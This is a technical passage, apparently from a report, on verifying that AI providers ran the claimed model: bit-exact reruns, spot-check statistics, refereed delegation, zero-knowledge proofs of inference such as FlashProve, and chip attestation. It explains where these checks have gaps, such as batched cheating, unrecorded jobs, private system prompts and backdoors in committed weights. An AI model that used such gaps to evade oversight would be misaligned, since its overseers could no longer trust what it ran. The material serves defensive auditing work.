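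TOPLOC has already been used outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained partly on text generated by computers that its developers did not control. The owners of those computers had to supply fingerprints with their work, without knowing which batches the developers would check. They received rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones. The checks ran up to 100 times faster than the generation. The developers tested the sampling and the data separately.

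### Reproducing every bit

All of these methods tolerate some difference between the provider's results and the verifier's, and a dishonest provider can exploit that tolerance, for example to hide information in its outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that verifiers usually don't need this tolerance. It distinguishes two things that people tend to call nondeterminism.

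True nondeterminism arises when several cores add their results to a shared total as each one finishes. The order of additions then depends on timing, and nobody can reproduce it afterwards. Otherwise, the order follows fixed rules but depends on conditions such as the batch size and the software version. A verifier who knows those conditions can reproduce the result exactly.

Cankaya tested this with unmodified versions of two popular programs for running models, on several types of Nvidia GPU, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Under the same conditions, repeated runs matched in every bit, even on different cards of the same type. The number of other requests in a batch often affected the results, but their text never did.

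The verifier can rerun the computation without having the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40, L40S and H100, on an ordinary processor. The program reproduces the order in which each chip's circuits add numbers and the chips' slightly inaccurate shortcuts for functions such as exponentials. Cankaya made a four-gigabyte table of the hardware's answers for every possible 32-bit input to the exponential function. With the model Qwen3-4B and a text of 4,000 tokens, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared in one attention block, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

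For a rerun of this kind, the provider has to record:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format it actually used
- how it divided the model among several GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the batch size each time the model ran

Only the last item changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number unless the server mixes reading new prompts with generating replies. The verifier also needs the temperature, the seed and the other sampling settings to turn logits into tokens.

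Some software for models with integer weights, however, uses additions whose order depends on timing. Cankaya found this in Kimi-K2-Thinking and in one of the routines for running a quantized Qwen3 8B, where switching to another routine fixed it. The imitation program doesn't cover the undocumented routines that Nvidia's library sometimes uses on the H100 for texts shorter than about 250 tokens. It also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although most of those that Cankaya ran repeatedly on real GPUs gave identical results. The experiments covered only Nvidia chips and did not include training, where additions that depend on timing are more common.

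If the verifier can reproduce the computation exactly, the check simply passes or fails. The provider can commit to an ordinary hash of one late set of activations, and the verifier can recompute the activations and compare hashes. Rounding errors also become useful evidence, because the last digits will usually differ if the provider uses a different type of GPU from the one it claims.

Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor is slow, but spot checks keep the work small. Cankaya considers a verifier who reruns 3,200 sequences a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. By the spot-check formula, this gives a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 0.1% of its records. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three modern server processors, and Cankaya expects imitating the GPU to take at least ten times as many.

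The 96% figure assumes the false records are scattered at random. Cankaya's 3,200 sequences come in 50 batches of 64, and if the false records filled whole batches, a sample of 50 batches would include a false batch only about 5% of the time. A verifier should therefore choose the sample size by counting batches, unless they have reason to think cheating would be spread evenly.

### Software that always adds in the same order

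A provider can also remove the effect of batch size by using batch-invariant software, which splits every sum the same way no matter how many requests the server is handling. When Thinking Machines Lab used such software, all 1,000 of its answers about Feynman were identical.

The fixed method slows the computation, because another method is often faster for a given batch. Thinking Machines Lab's version of matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than Nvidia's. Cankaya cites this figure as the loss in throughput, but it covers only that one operation. When Thinking Machines tested a whole server, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 62% longer.

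Later versions caused smaller slowdowns. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published later the same month, reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another popular program for serving models. LMSYS still recommended the setting mainly for debugging. According to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek describes the overhead of its batch-invariant software as minimal in its April 2026 report on DeepSeek-V4. Unoptimised code may therefore have caused most of the earlier slowdowns.

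Chu and colleagues' system needs less computation because it runs the ordinary software and repeats a step with deterministic software only when the two leading logits are close. It made the replies fully reproducible on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B while repeating 19% and 15% of the steps, respectively. This added about half as much delay as repeating every step. The leading logits were close much more often in a reasoning model based on Qwen 7B, so the system had to repeat almost half of the steps.

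Cankaya points out that batch-invariant software has a drawback for some verifiers. Because batch size doesn't affect the outputs, a verifier can't use them to detect a false claim about batch size. This doesn't matter to a customer who only wants the right answer, but an inspector who wants to know how much work a chip was doing might prefer software whose results depend on batch size.

### Two providers and a referee

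Some customers can't rerun a model because they lack the hardware. They could give the same job to several providers and accept the majority's answer, but that works only if most of the providers are honest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method called refereed delegation, which needs only one of the providers to be honest.

If the providers all return the same result, the customer accepts it. If two of them disagree, their computations must have started from the same point and diverged at some step. A referee, who may be the customer, looks for that step.

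1. Each provider sends hashes of its intermediate results at regular intervals. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge.
2. The providers rerun that interval and send hashes at shorter intervals, until the referee has narrowed the dispute down to one step.
3. Within that step, the providers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
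4. The referee settles the dispute over that one operation, recomputing it if necessary.

With 20 hashes per round, for example, the referee can locate one step among 8,000 in three rounds, since 8,000 is 20 × 20 × 20. The providers have to rerun less than 6% of the job. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee can look it up in the description of the model, and if they disagree about an input, the earlier hashes show who is right. Otherwise, the referee recomputes one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

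The method requires honest providers to get results identical in every bit, even on different GPUs. This is a stronger requirement than batch invariance, which only makes results repeatable on one setup. To meet it, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions on all supported hardware. RepOps added 58% to the running time of a Llama model with 1 billion weights on one A100, 98% to that of one with 8 billion on a larger A100, and 218% to that of the smaller model on an older GPU. It supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, whereas commercial services mostly use 16 bits or fewer and spread large models over several GPUs.

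The customer also has to pay for the job at least twice. Arun and colleagues estimate the total overhead at less than tenfold, compared with at least 10,000-fold for the cryptographic proofs available when they wrote.

The guarantee holds only if at least one provider is honest. If all the providers return the same wrong answer, no dispute arises and the customer accepts it. If they return different wrong answers, the referee rejects all but one and accepts the last. Arun and colleagues add that supposedly independent providers may share a fault because they rent from the same data centre. To use this method, the hospital would have to send patients' notes to a second company, which would also need the weights of M.

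Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, apply the one-honest-party idea to the verifiers. One provider runs the request, and several randomly chosen verifiers process the finished text in a single pass. Any one of them can prove misconduct by pointing to a mismatch with activations that the provider committed to earlier. VeriLLM estimates that such a check takes about 1% of the compute needed to generate the text, far less than Karvonen and colleagues' three-to-fivefold gain would suggest, perhaps because a busy server generating replies in large batches already uses its chips efficiently.

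Since providers are honest nearly all the time, a paid verifier can earn its fee by approving everything without doing any work. VeriLLM therefore makes each verifier commit to its own activations and later reveal a random selection, so a verifier that skipped the computation risks losing a deposit. VeriLLM proves that honest work is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by being the only one to deviate. The proof assumes that participants care about the rewards and deposits, but a state with a secret to protect might not.

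### What a rerun requires

Rerunning the computation requires the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but the owner of a closed model rarely gives them to customers. If M is closed, the hospital can't check its summaries this way. The developer can still check its own servers, and an auditor could too if the developer granted access.

The verifier also needs the complete input, including the system prompt and, in the hospital's case, the patients' notes. The hospital can rerun its own requests without showing them to anyone new. An outside auditor who samples from all of a provider's traffic would read customers' medical questions and business plans, unless the provider limited the sample to those who had agreed.

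The verifier must rerun the computation on hardware it trusts. If the provider supplies the machine, a match may show only that two of the provider's machines agree. Cankaya's program helps because it runs on ordinary processors, which a verifier can buy from any shop without having to use the provider's supplier.

Finally, the provider's records have to be truthful. A false entry that affects the arithmetic will usually cause a mismatch. If the provider added an instruction to the system prompt and left it out of the record, the verifier's logits would differ from the provider's and the check would probably fail, unless the instruction had very little effect and the check allowed small differences. But a job that the provider never recorded causes no mismatch, because the verifier has nothing to rerun.

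## Can a mathematical proof replace the rerun?

To rerun a request, the hospital would need M's weights and enough computing power to run the model. A cryptographic proof of inference removes both requirements. The provider does extra computation to produce the proof, usually a file of a few megabytes, and the hospital checks it on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights.

The obstacle has been the amount of extra computation a proof requires. In 2025 Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000 or more times the original computation. By November 2026 it had fallen to 70 to 95 times for a prototype that proves replies from a model with 400 billion weights, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

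### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product without multiplying the matrices again. Suppose

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The true product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the prover claims C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], with 51 instead of 50 in the last place. The verifier flips a coin for each column of C, which gives a vector r of zeros and ones, and compares A·(B·r) with C·r. If C were the true product, the two results would always agree. For the false C, there are four possible outcomes:

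| r | A·(B·r) | C·r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

A random vector exposes the error half the time. If the verifier repeats the test with 20 independent vectors, the chance that all of them miss it is 1/2^20, or less than one in a million.

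The check catches any other false product at least half the time. When every coin is fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, that coin's two outcomes give errors in the row's total that differ by exactly the size of the wrong entry's error, so at most one outcome can make the total correct.

The test saves work because it never multiplies two matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, while each round of the test takes 3n². For n = 10,000, the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications and each round takes 300 million, so even 20 rounds take less than 1% of the work of the original computation. As with spot checks, the prover must commit to C before learning r.

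Freivalds' test alone doesn't help the hospital much. The verifier has to read both matrices, and one of them usually holds the weights. Rounding would also make honestly computed products fail the test, and a language model does more than multiply matrices. Proofs of inference also check at a random point, but add techniques to handle these three problems.

### The steps of a proof of inference

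The designs differ in detail, but they generally work like this:

1. The provider commits to the weights, once per model.
2. It runs the model on the customer's request and keeps every intermediate value.
3. It writes each layer of the model as equations over a finite field.
4. It proves the matrix products with the sumcheck protocol and the other steps with lookup tables.
5. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

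The simplest finite field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. Every sum or product is reduced to its remainder after division by p. With p = 101, for example, 60 + 50 gives 9. Nothing is rounded, so every calculation has exactly one right answer, and the verifier doesn't have to decide how large a mismatch to accept from an honest provider.

The drawback is that the model must also work in whole numbers, at least for most of its arithmetic. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenLLM* that representing real numbers in a finite field takes extra computation and memory and can lose precision. The specification must also name the version of M that the proof covers. If the proof covers a whole-number version but the server ran the usual floating-point version, some tokens may differ, and an honest provider would then be unable to prove the reply it sent.

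### The sumcheck protocol

Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. The last entry in the example is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1992, lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

To see how it works, replace each pair of numbers with a straight line. The line a(x) = 3 + x equals 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1. The line b(x) = 6 + 2x equals 6 and 8 at the same points. Their product is

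h(x) = a(x) · b(x) = 2x² + 12x + 18

and the entry is h(0) + h(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.

The verifier asks the prover for the polynomial h and checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. A prover who claims 51 can't send the true h, whose values add up to 50, and has to send another polynomial, such as q(x) = 3x² + 12x + 18, whose values at 0 and 1 are 18 and 33. The verifier then picks a random number, say 5, and compares q(5) with a(5) · b(5). Modulo p = 101, q(5) = 153 reduces to 52 and a(5) · b(5) = 8 × 16 = 128 reduces to 27, so the verifier rejects the claim because the values differ.

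Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so any false polynomial the prover sends passes with probability at most 2/p.

With only two terms, the protocol takes longer than adding them up, but it saves the verifier work on long sums. A sum of 4,096 terms becomes a polynomial in 12 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and the protocol takes 12 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial in one variable, which represents the sum over the variables still to come. The verifier checks it against the previous claim and fixes that variable at a random value. A prover who starts with a false total has to keep making false claims in later rounds unless one of the random values happens to make the next claim true. After 12 rounds there is no sum left, and the verifier only needs the value of the original polynomial at a single random point. If p is close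 to 2^64, the verifier accepts a false total with a probability of roughly one in a billion billion.

A verifier can check all the entries of the claimed product at once. It uses a random point to combine them into one number, much as Freivalds' vector combined the columns, and runs the protocol on that number.

The final value depends on the layer's inputs and its weights. The inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the hospital treats their value as a new claim and repeats the process one layer back, until it reaches the prompt, which it knows. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum devised this way of chaining layers. For the weights, the hospital uses the commitment. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments to polynomials that let the prover reveal the value at one chosen point, with evidence that the value is correct. The hospital therefore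 needs only one number that combines the weights and doesn't have to read billions of them.

### Lookup tables and hashes

Between matrix products, a language model applies functions such as exponentials and square roots, which are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. The prover and verifier instead agree on a table of inputs and correct outputs, which has 256 rows for a function of one 8-bit number. The prover then shows that every input-output pair it used appears in the table. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the work of proving grows with both the number of lookups and the size of the table, so greater precision requires more work.

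The sumcheck protocol as described needs the verifier to send a new random number in each round. To produce a file that anyone can check later, the prover instead computes each number as a hash of everything it has sent so far. It can't compute the hash until it has settled on a message, so it can't choose the message to suit the number. But a dishonest prover can now make as many attempts as it likes in private, so an error rate of one in a million, which is fine with a live verifier, would be far too high for such a file. Designers often aim for about one in 2^100.

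### What zero knowledge adds

A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. The polynomials in the sumcheck protocol depend on the weights, so a customer who collected enough proofs might learn something about the weights. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by adding random masks that cancel out in the verifier's checks.

A proof's ability to hide the weights matters most for closed models, whose owners rarely share the weights that a rerun needs. The proof can also keep the prompt private, so an outside auditor could check a proof about a summary of a patient's notes without reading the notes. But in many designs, including that of Sanjaya and colleagues, the verifier has to know the model's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers), which some companies also keep secret.

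### What the proofs cost

Xia and colleagues explain that proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for approximate arithmetic on numbers with few bits, while proofs need exact arithmetic in a finite field, on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and these can take up far more space than the model. When they measured zkLLM, an early proof system for language models, recomputing those values in the finite field took up to 44% of the proving time.

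Sanjaya and colleagues compared the time needed to run GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with the time needed to prove the result. On a machine with 192 processor cores, running the model on 64 tokens took 94.55 milliseconds, and proving the result with a system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Using more than 16 threads didn't speed up the proof, because memory couldn't supply data to the cores fast enough. Going from 64 to 256 tokens raised the memory needed from 240 to 532 gigabytes. They made the proof up to 6.84 times faster by splitting it into parts that run in parallel, with shared commitments to the values where the parts meet.

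Xia and colleagues collected the figures for the first five systems in the table below. The last row comes from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System and date | Model | Hardware | Reported cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| zkGPT, August 2025 | GPT-2 | Server without GPUs | 21.8 seconds for one pass |
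| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Server without GPUs | 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Server without GPUs | 86 tokens a minute |
| zkAgent, 2026 | GPT-2 | Server without GPUs | About 0.3 seconds per generated token |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 GPU, 24 processor cores | About 110 tokens a second |

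The trend is clear, but dividing one row by another doesn't measure progress, because the systems ran on different hardware and used different input lengths, levels of quantization and levels of security. They also didn't all prove the same thing. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports proving GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, but *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes that as a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve covers a whole generated reply and, like a rerun, processes all the tokens of the finished text together. Checking the proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds, and spreading the proof over several machines raised the proving speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

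Reported times for the same system can differ widely. Xia and colleagues list zkGPT at 21.8 seconds for an input they infer was 32 tokens long. Sanjaya and colleagues report 147.7 seconds for twice as many tokens on a different machine.

### What Attestable has published

Three mathematicians founded the Israeli startup Attestable in 2025. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* describes the company's plan to let AI laboratories and governments prove to one another how they operate their systems. In its funding announcement on August 11, 2026, the company wrote that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem.

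The details were in a separate technical post, which the IT company noze examined the next day in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The speed of 53 tokens a second was for a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, and it rose to 77 with four sequences of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs took up 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes, and an ordinary processor checked them in 157 to 648 milliseconds. Inputs were limited to 16,000 tokens, though Gemma 4 itself accepts 256,000, and matrix products had to be in whole numbers. Attestable called both limits temporary. It described the figures as alpha results and expected large further improvements.

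As of August 12, Attestable hadn't named its proof system or published a soundness analysis, the total proving time, the memory required, or code for repeating the test. It claimed 100 bits of security, which corresponds to the one-in-2^100 target, but outsiders couldn't check this. Soundness matters more here than speed because outsiders can time a proof, but only an analysis of the design can show that producing a false one is infeasible.

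### FlashProve

Anthropic published much more about FlashProve, including the code. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to expose a dishonest relay or an attacker who alters outgoing text.

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The amount of computation FlashProve needs depends mainly on those 17 billion. FlashProve also proves many requests together after the model has answered them, and loads the weights a few layers at a time, so one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can produce the proofs.

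Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers around 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a customer's processor checks it in about 17 seconds. The overhead is about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, or about 94 times when the ordinary server runs at the heaviest load Anthropic tested.

These figures depend on having plenty of requests to prove, because the speed of 110 tokens a second is for batches of 24. Razzaq gives 17.4 tokens a second for a single request, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens. The prompt and reply together can't exceed that length, which is roughly 750 words, so many patients' notes wouldn't fit.

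### Proving only a sample of requests

Few customers would pay 70 times the normal price to have every summary proved, so the hospital can instead choose 300 past requests at random and ask for proofs of those. It already holds the replies, so the provider can't change them after learning which ones it must prove. By the spot-check formula, this gives a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 1% of its replies. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one GPU about 47 minutes, and checking them would take the hospital's processor about an hour and a half.

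*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) builds a full auditing scheme on this principle. The provider can keep its fast, inexact arithmetic because the proof shows how far its numbers are from those of an ideal version of the model, rather than requiring an exact match.

1. The provider commits to the full-precision model.
2. It answers requests in the usual way. At every point where the model makes a choice, such as picking a token, it records the scores behind that choice, and it sends the customer a commitment to this record with the reply.
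3. An auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's. After each reply, the auditor reveals who they are and asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model over the same text, with the same choices, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the full-precision ones.

Guo and colleagues measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities for the next token on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps with Llama 3 70B in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, at 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic, and at 11% when the much smaller Llama 3 8B produced the replies.

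The scheme flags a request if too many of its steps have a large distance. Guo and colleagues set the threshold high enough that, by their estimate, it flags fewer than one honest request in 100,000. At that setting, the scheme caught 42 to 99% of requests that a substitute model had answered, but only 1.3 to 10.3% of requests that used 8-bit arithmetic.

A test that misses most false replies can still work if the auditor repeats it often enough. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of false replies. Each audit then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a false reply, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one. So that no provider fails because of a single flag, Guo and colleagues propose running 3,000 audits a day and failing the provider if four or more are flagged. An honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in ten million.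 A dishonest one would have at least a 30% chance of being caught each day, so its chance of going a month without being caught would be about two in 100,000.

IMMACULATE also covers billing for invented reasoning tokens, a fraud that no test of the visible text can detect. Many services charge for reasoning tokens they keep hidden, so the customer has to trust the provider's count. In IMMACULATE, the proof has to account for every billed token, so invented tokens count as a departure from the model.

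Recording the scores slowed the service by 0.3 to 1.0%, but the prototype doesn't produce a zero-knowledge proof, so that figure excludes the overhead of generating one. Instead, it runs the full-precision check inside an Intel trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the chip that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The auditor has to trust this hardware. Guo and colleagues treat such hardware and zero-knowledge proofs as interchangeable ways of verifying a computation, but acknowledge that the proofs offer stronger guarantees with much higher overhead. Their tests don't establish whether that overhead would be acceptable in their scheme.

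Even with the trusted hardware, the check took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference. At 400 times, 3,000 audits take as much computation as 1.2 million ordinary requests. That is about 0.1% of the daily work of a provider that handles a billion requests a day. A small provider with 100,000 requests a day would need just as many audits, so it would use 12 times as much computation on audits as on its customers' requests. The scheme also assumes that the provider only wants to make money, cheats on at least a tenth of its requests and can't recognise the auditor.

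### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a reply was computed with the weights behind a commitment, but not that those weights are the advertised model. If M is open, outsiders can compare the commitment with the published weights. If M is closed, the hospital has to trust the developer or an auditor who has examined the weights, although researchers have also built proofs that committed weights achieved a given score on a test. Every customer must also receive the same commitment, because otherwise two hospitals could hold valid proofs for two different models.

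A verifier also can't determine what a committed model computes from its size. Xia and colleagues cite Gong, Liu and Li (2026), who showed that a proof can pass verification for a model that has the declared architecture and number of weights but actually computes only what a much smaller model would.

The hospital should also check exactly what statement the proof establishes. If the statement allows a private system prompt, the provider can add instructions that the hospital never sees, and the proof will still be valid. The statement also needs to specify the sampling settings and, as in Token-DiFR, a seed that the provider couldn't choose. Otherwise the proof may show only that the model could have written this summary.

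Software errors are another risk, because a program may not follow the protocol that a theorem covers. FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anthropic's team proved in Lean that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and the two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match, so people still have to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs hasn't been formally checked in this way. A fault in it could leak information about the weights or cause proofs of true claims to fail, but it couldn't get a false claim past a sound verifier.

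Finally, soundness depends on assumptions about what an attacker can't compute. Some proof systems build their commitments on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. FlashProve uses hash functions, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Such assumptions can weaken without warning. In December 2026, The Record reported on unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*). US officials saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. While the discoveries remain secret, outsiders can't tell whether they affect any of the systems used to prove inference.

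## What does a signed statement from a chip show?

A proof from FlashProve takes about 70 times as much computing time as the reply itself. A customer willing to trust a chip maker can get a different kind of evidence that adds a few percent to the computing time. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the chip signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the software it loaded. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. In the hospital's case, the provider would run the chip, a company such as Intel would secure it, and the hospital would keep control of its patients' notes.

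### How remote attestation works

Suppose the provider serves M from such a machine, and the hospital wants evidence before it sends any notes.

1. At the factory, the maker gives the chip a secret key that ordinary software can't read, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement.
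3. The program that will serve the model creates its own key pair inside the TEE. The hospital sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number, a hash of the program's public key, and the version of the chip's firmware.
5. The hospital checks the certificate, the signature, the random number and the firmware version. It then compares the measurement with the hash that the software's publisher has released. If everything matches, it encrypts the notes so that only the program can read them.

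The measurement usually works as a chain. If sᵢ is the i-th piece of software to load, H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end, then

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(sᵢ))

Software can extend the hash chain but can't reset it, so a tampered component can't erase its own hash once it is running. Changing any component or the load order changes the final value.

The random number prevents the provider from reusing a report from last month, when the machine may have been running different software. The program's public key links the report to the hospital's session, because only the measured program can decrypt what the hospital sends.

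The firmware version matters because makers find flaws in chips they have already sold. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel releases corrected components, machine owners install them, and customers can use attestation to check that the corrections are in place.

### Adding the GPU and the weights

Most of a language model's arithmetic runs on GPUs, but the program that controls it runs on an ordinary processor. Cai and colleagues describe how to protect both. The processor's TEE shields a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the owner of the physical computer. Nvidia's equivalent shields the GPU's memory and secures the connection between the two chips.

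The GPU has its own key and produces its own report, which the program in the virtual machine can check before sending the GPU any work. The processor's report covers this program, so a customer who has read the program's code knows that it would refuse a GPU that failed the check. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluates this combination on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs. The setup uses a checking service from each chip maker, so the customer has to trust both companies.

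A chip can also fail attestation when nothing is wrong with its security. Nvidia has a repair for some of its Hopper GPUs that permanently turns off a faulty memory channel and leaves the rest of the chip working normally. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and Nvidia warned that repaired GPUs could fail attestation under certain driver versions. When a check compares hashes, even a harmless change makes it fail unless someone adds the new value to the list of accepted ones.

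Large models need several GPUs. NVIDIA's August release notes (2025) list single-GPU set-ups for confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell chips, and a separate mode, Protected PCIe, for eight Hopper GPUs working together.

Measuring the operating system and the serving program does not cover the weights, which load from disk afterwards. In Cai and colleagues' design, the serving program hashes the weights and checks that a given model name always goes with the same hash. That check is part of the measured software, so the report covers the weights indirectly. The serving program has to be open source, but the weights can stay private. If M is closed, the hospital learns only that the name "M" always refers to the same file, as with a commitment.

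### What follows from a valid report

In its guide to TDX, a TEE for virtual machines, Intel describes attestation as a way for software to show a remote party that it "has been properly instantiated on a platform", meaning that it was loaded correctly. If the hospital trusts the hardware, a valid report establishes that a genuine chip loaded software with a certain hash, and that this software holds a certain key. When the software also checks the weights, the report is good evidence for the weights claim.

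To check the output claim, the hospital, or someone it trusts, must also read the serving program and conclude that it runs M on each request with the agreed settings and returns the result. The report covers a setting only if it is part of the measured software or of a file that the software checks. For example, a system prompt that the provider supplies while the program is running doesn't change the measurement.

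A valid report doesn't show that the program is correct. If Anthropic had served the build with its 2025 compiler fault from a TEE and published the build's hash, every report would have matched that hash even though some answers were wrong. The measurement also describes the program at load time, so someone who later exploits a flaw in the program can change what it does without changing the measurement.

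The report also does not support claims about how M behaves. A backdoor in M would be part of the file whose hash the hospital has approved, so the hash would still match. An auditor who has tested M can use attestation to tie the test results to that file, but the evidence of safety comes from the tests.

A report covers one machine, so it can't support a claim that the provider runs no other computation. The provider could run ten attested servers and a thousand others that never produce a report. For the same reason, attestation protects customers only if their own software requires a valid report from the machine that will handle their request, and sends nothing without one.

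### What it costs

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead by running Llama 3 8B on one H100, with and without the TEE.

| | One request at a time | 64 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second without the TEE | 117 | 971 |
| Tokens per second with the TEE | 99 | 943 |
| Loss of throughput | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Time to first token without the TEE | 65 ms | 68 ms |
| Time to first token with the TEE | 71 ms | 79 ms |

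Providers serve many customers at once and charge by the token, so the 2.9% figure matters most to them. The extra 11 milliseconds before the first token is a 16% increase, but a doctor waiting for a summary wouldn't notice it. These measurements are for a small model on a single GPU. A model spread over several GPUs also has to move data between them, and protecting that traffic could add more overhead.

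Even a 15% overhead is small enough for a provider to attest every request, so customers who accept the hardware's guarantee don't need the spot checks that make cryptographic proofs practical.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a large service on attestation. *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes servers with Apple's own chips that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. The main aim is to prevent anyone at Apple from reading a request, which depends on identifying the software on each server.

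The customer's phone receives a list of servers, validates their certificates, and compares their attested measurements with a public log of software releases. It then encrypts the request so that only servers whose software appears in the log can read it. The log is append-only, so outsiders can tell if Apple removes an entry.

Apple promised to publish every production software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update became available. It also promised research tools and the source code of some security-critical parts. A release could handle requests for weeks before outsiders examined it, but Apple couldn't later deny having approved it. The public log also makes it harder to show different customers different software. Private commitments to a closed model's weights don't solve that problem.

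Several restrictions make the measurements more informative. The servers can run only code that Apple has signed in advance, and nobody can add more code while they are running. They have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, the tool administrators normally use to control a machine from afar. The model files have the same protection against changes as the code.

Apple makes these chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs the servers. Customers get strong protection against a dishonest administrator, but those who suspect Apple itself have to rely on Apple's own certificate. The outside evidence comes from researchers who study the published software and from an independent observer who monitors the inspection of new servers.

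In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that combines Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, while Apple keeps control of the software. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so forging it would take more than one maker's key. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the service and lets researchers inspect the software outside the protected virtual machine as well as inside it. Apple introduced the extension as a summer preview, with the protections arriving gradually.

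### What rented machines attest

Other companies can build attested AI services on rented machines, but what a customer can learn from the attestation depends on the cloud provider. An engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on trusted execution environments (TEEs), compares the three largest providers in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

On Google Cloud, a customer who checks an Intel report directly can confirm that the chip is genuine and that the firmware matches a binary Google has published. But the report doesn't show that the machine is in a Google building. Google also hasn't published the firmware's source code, so outsiders can inspect the binary but can't rebuild it. A separate Google service, Confidential Space, issues statements signed by Google, but only for software packaged in a particular way.

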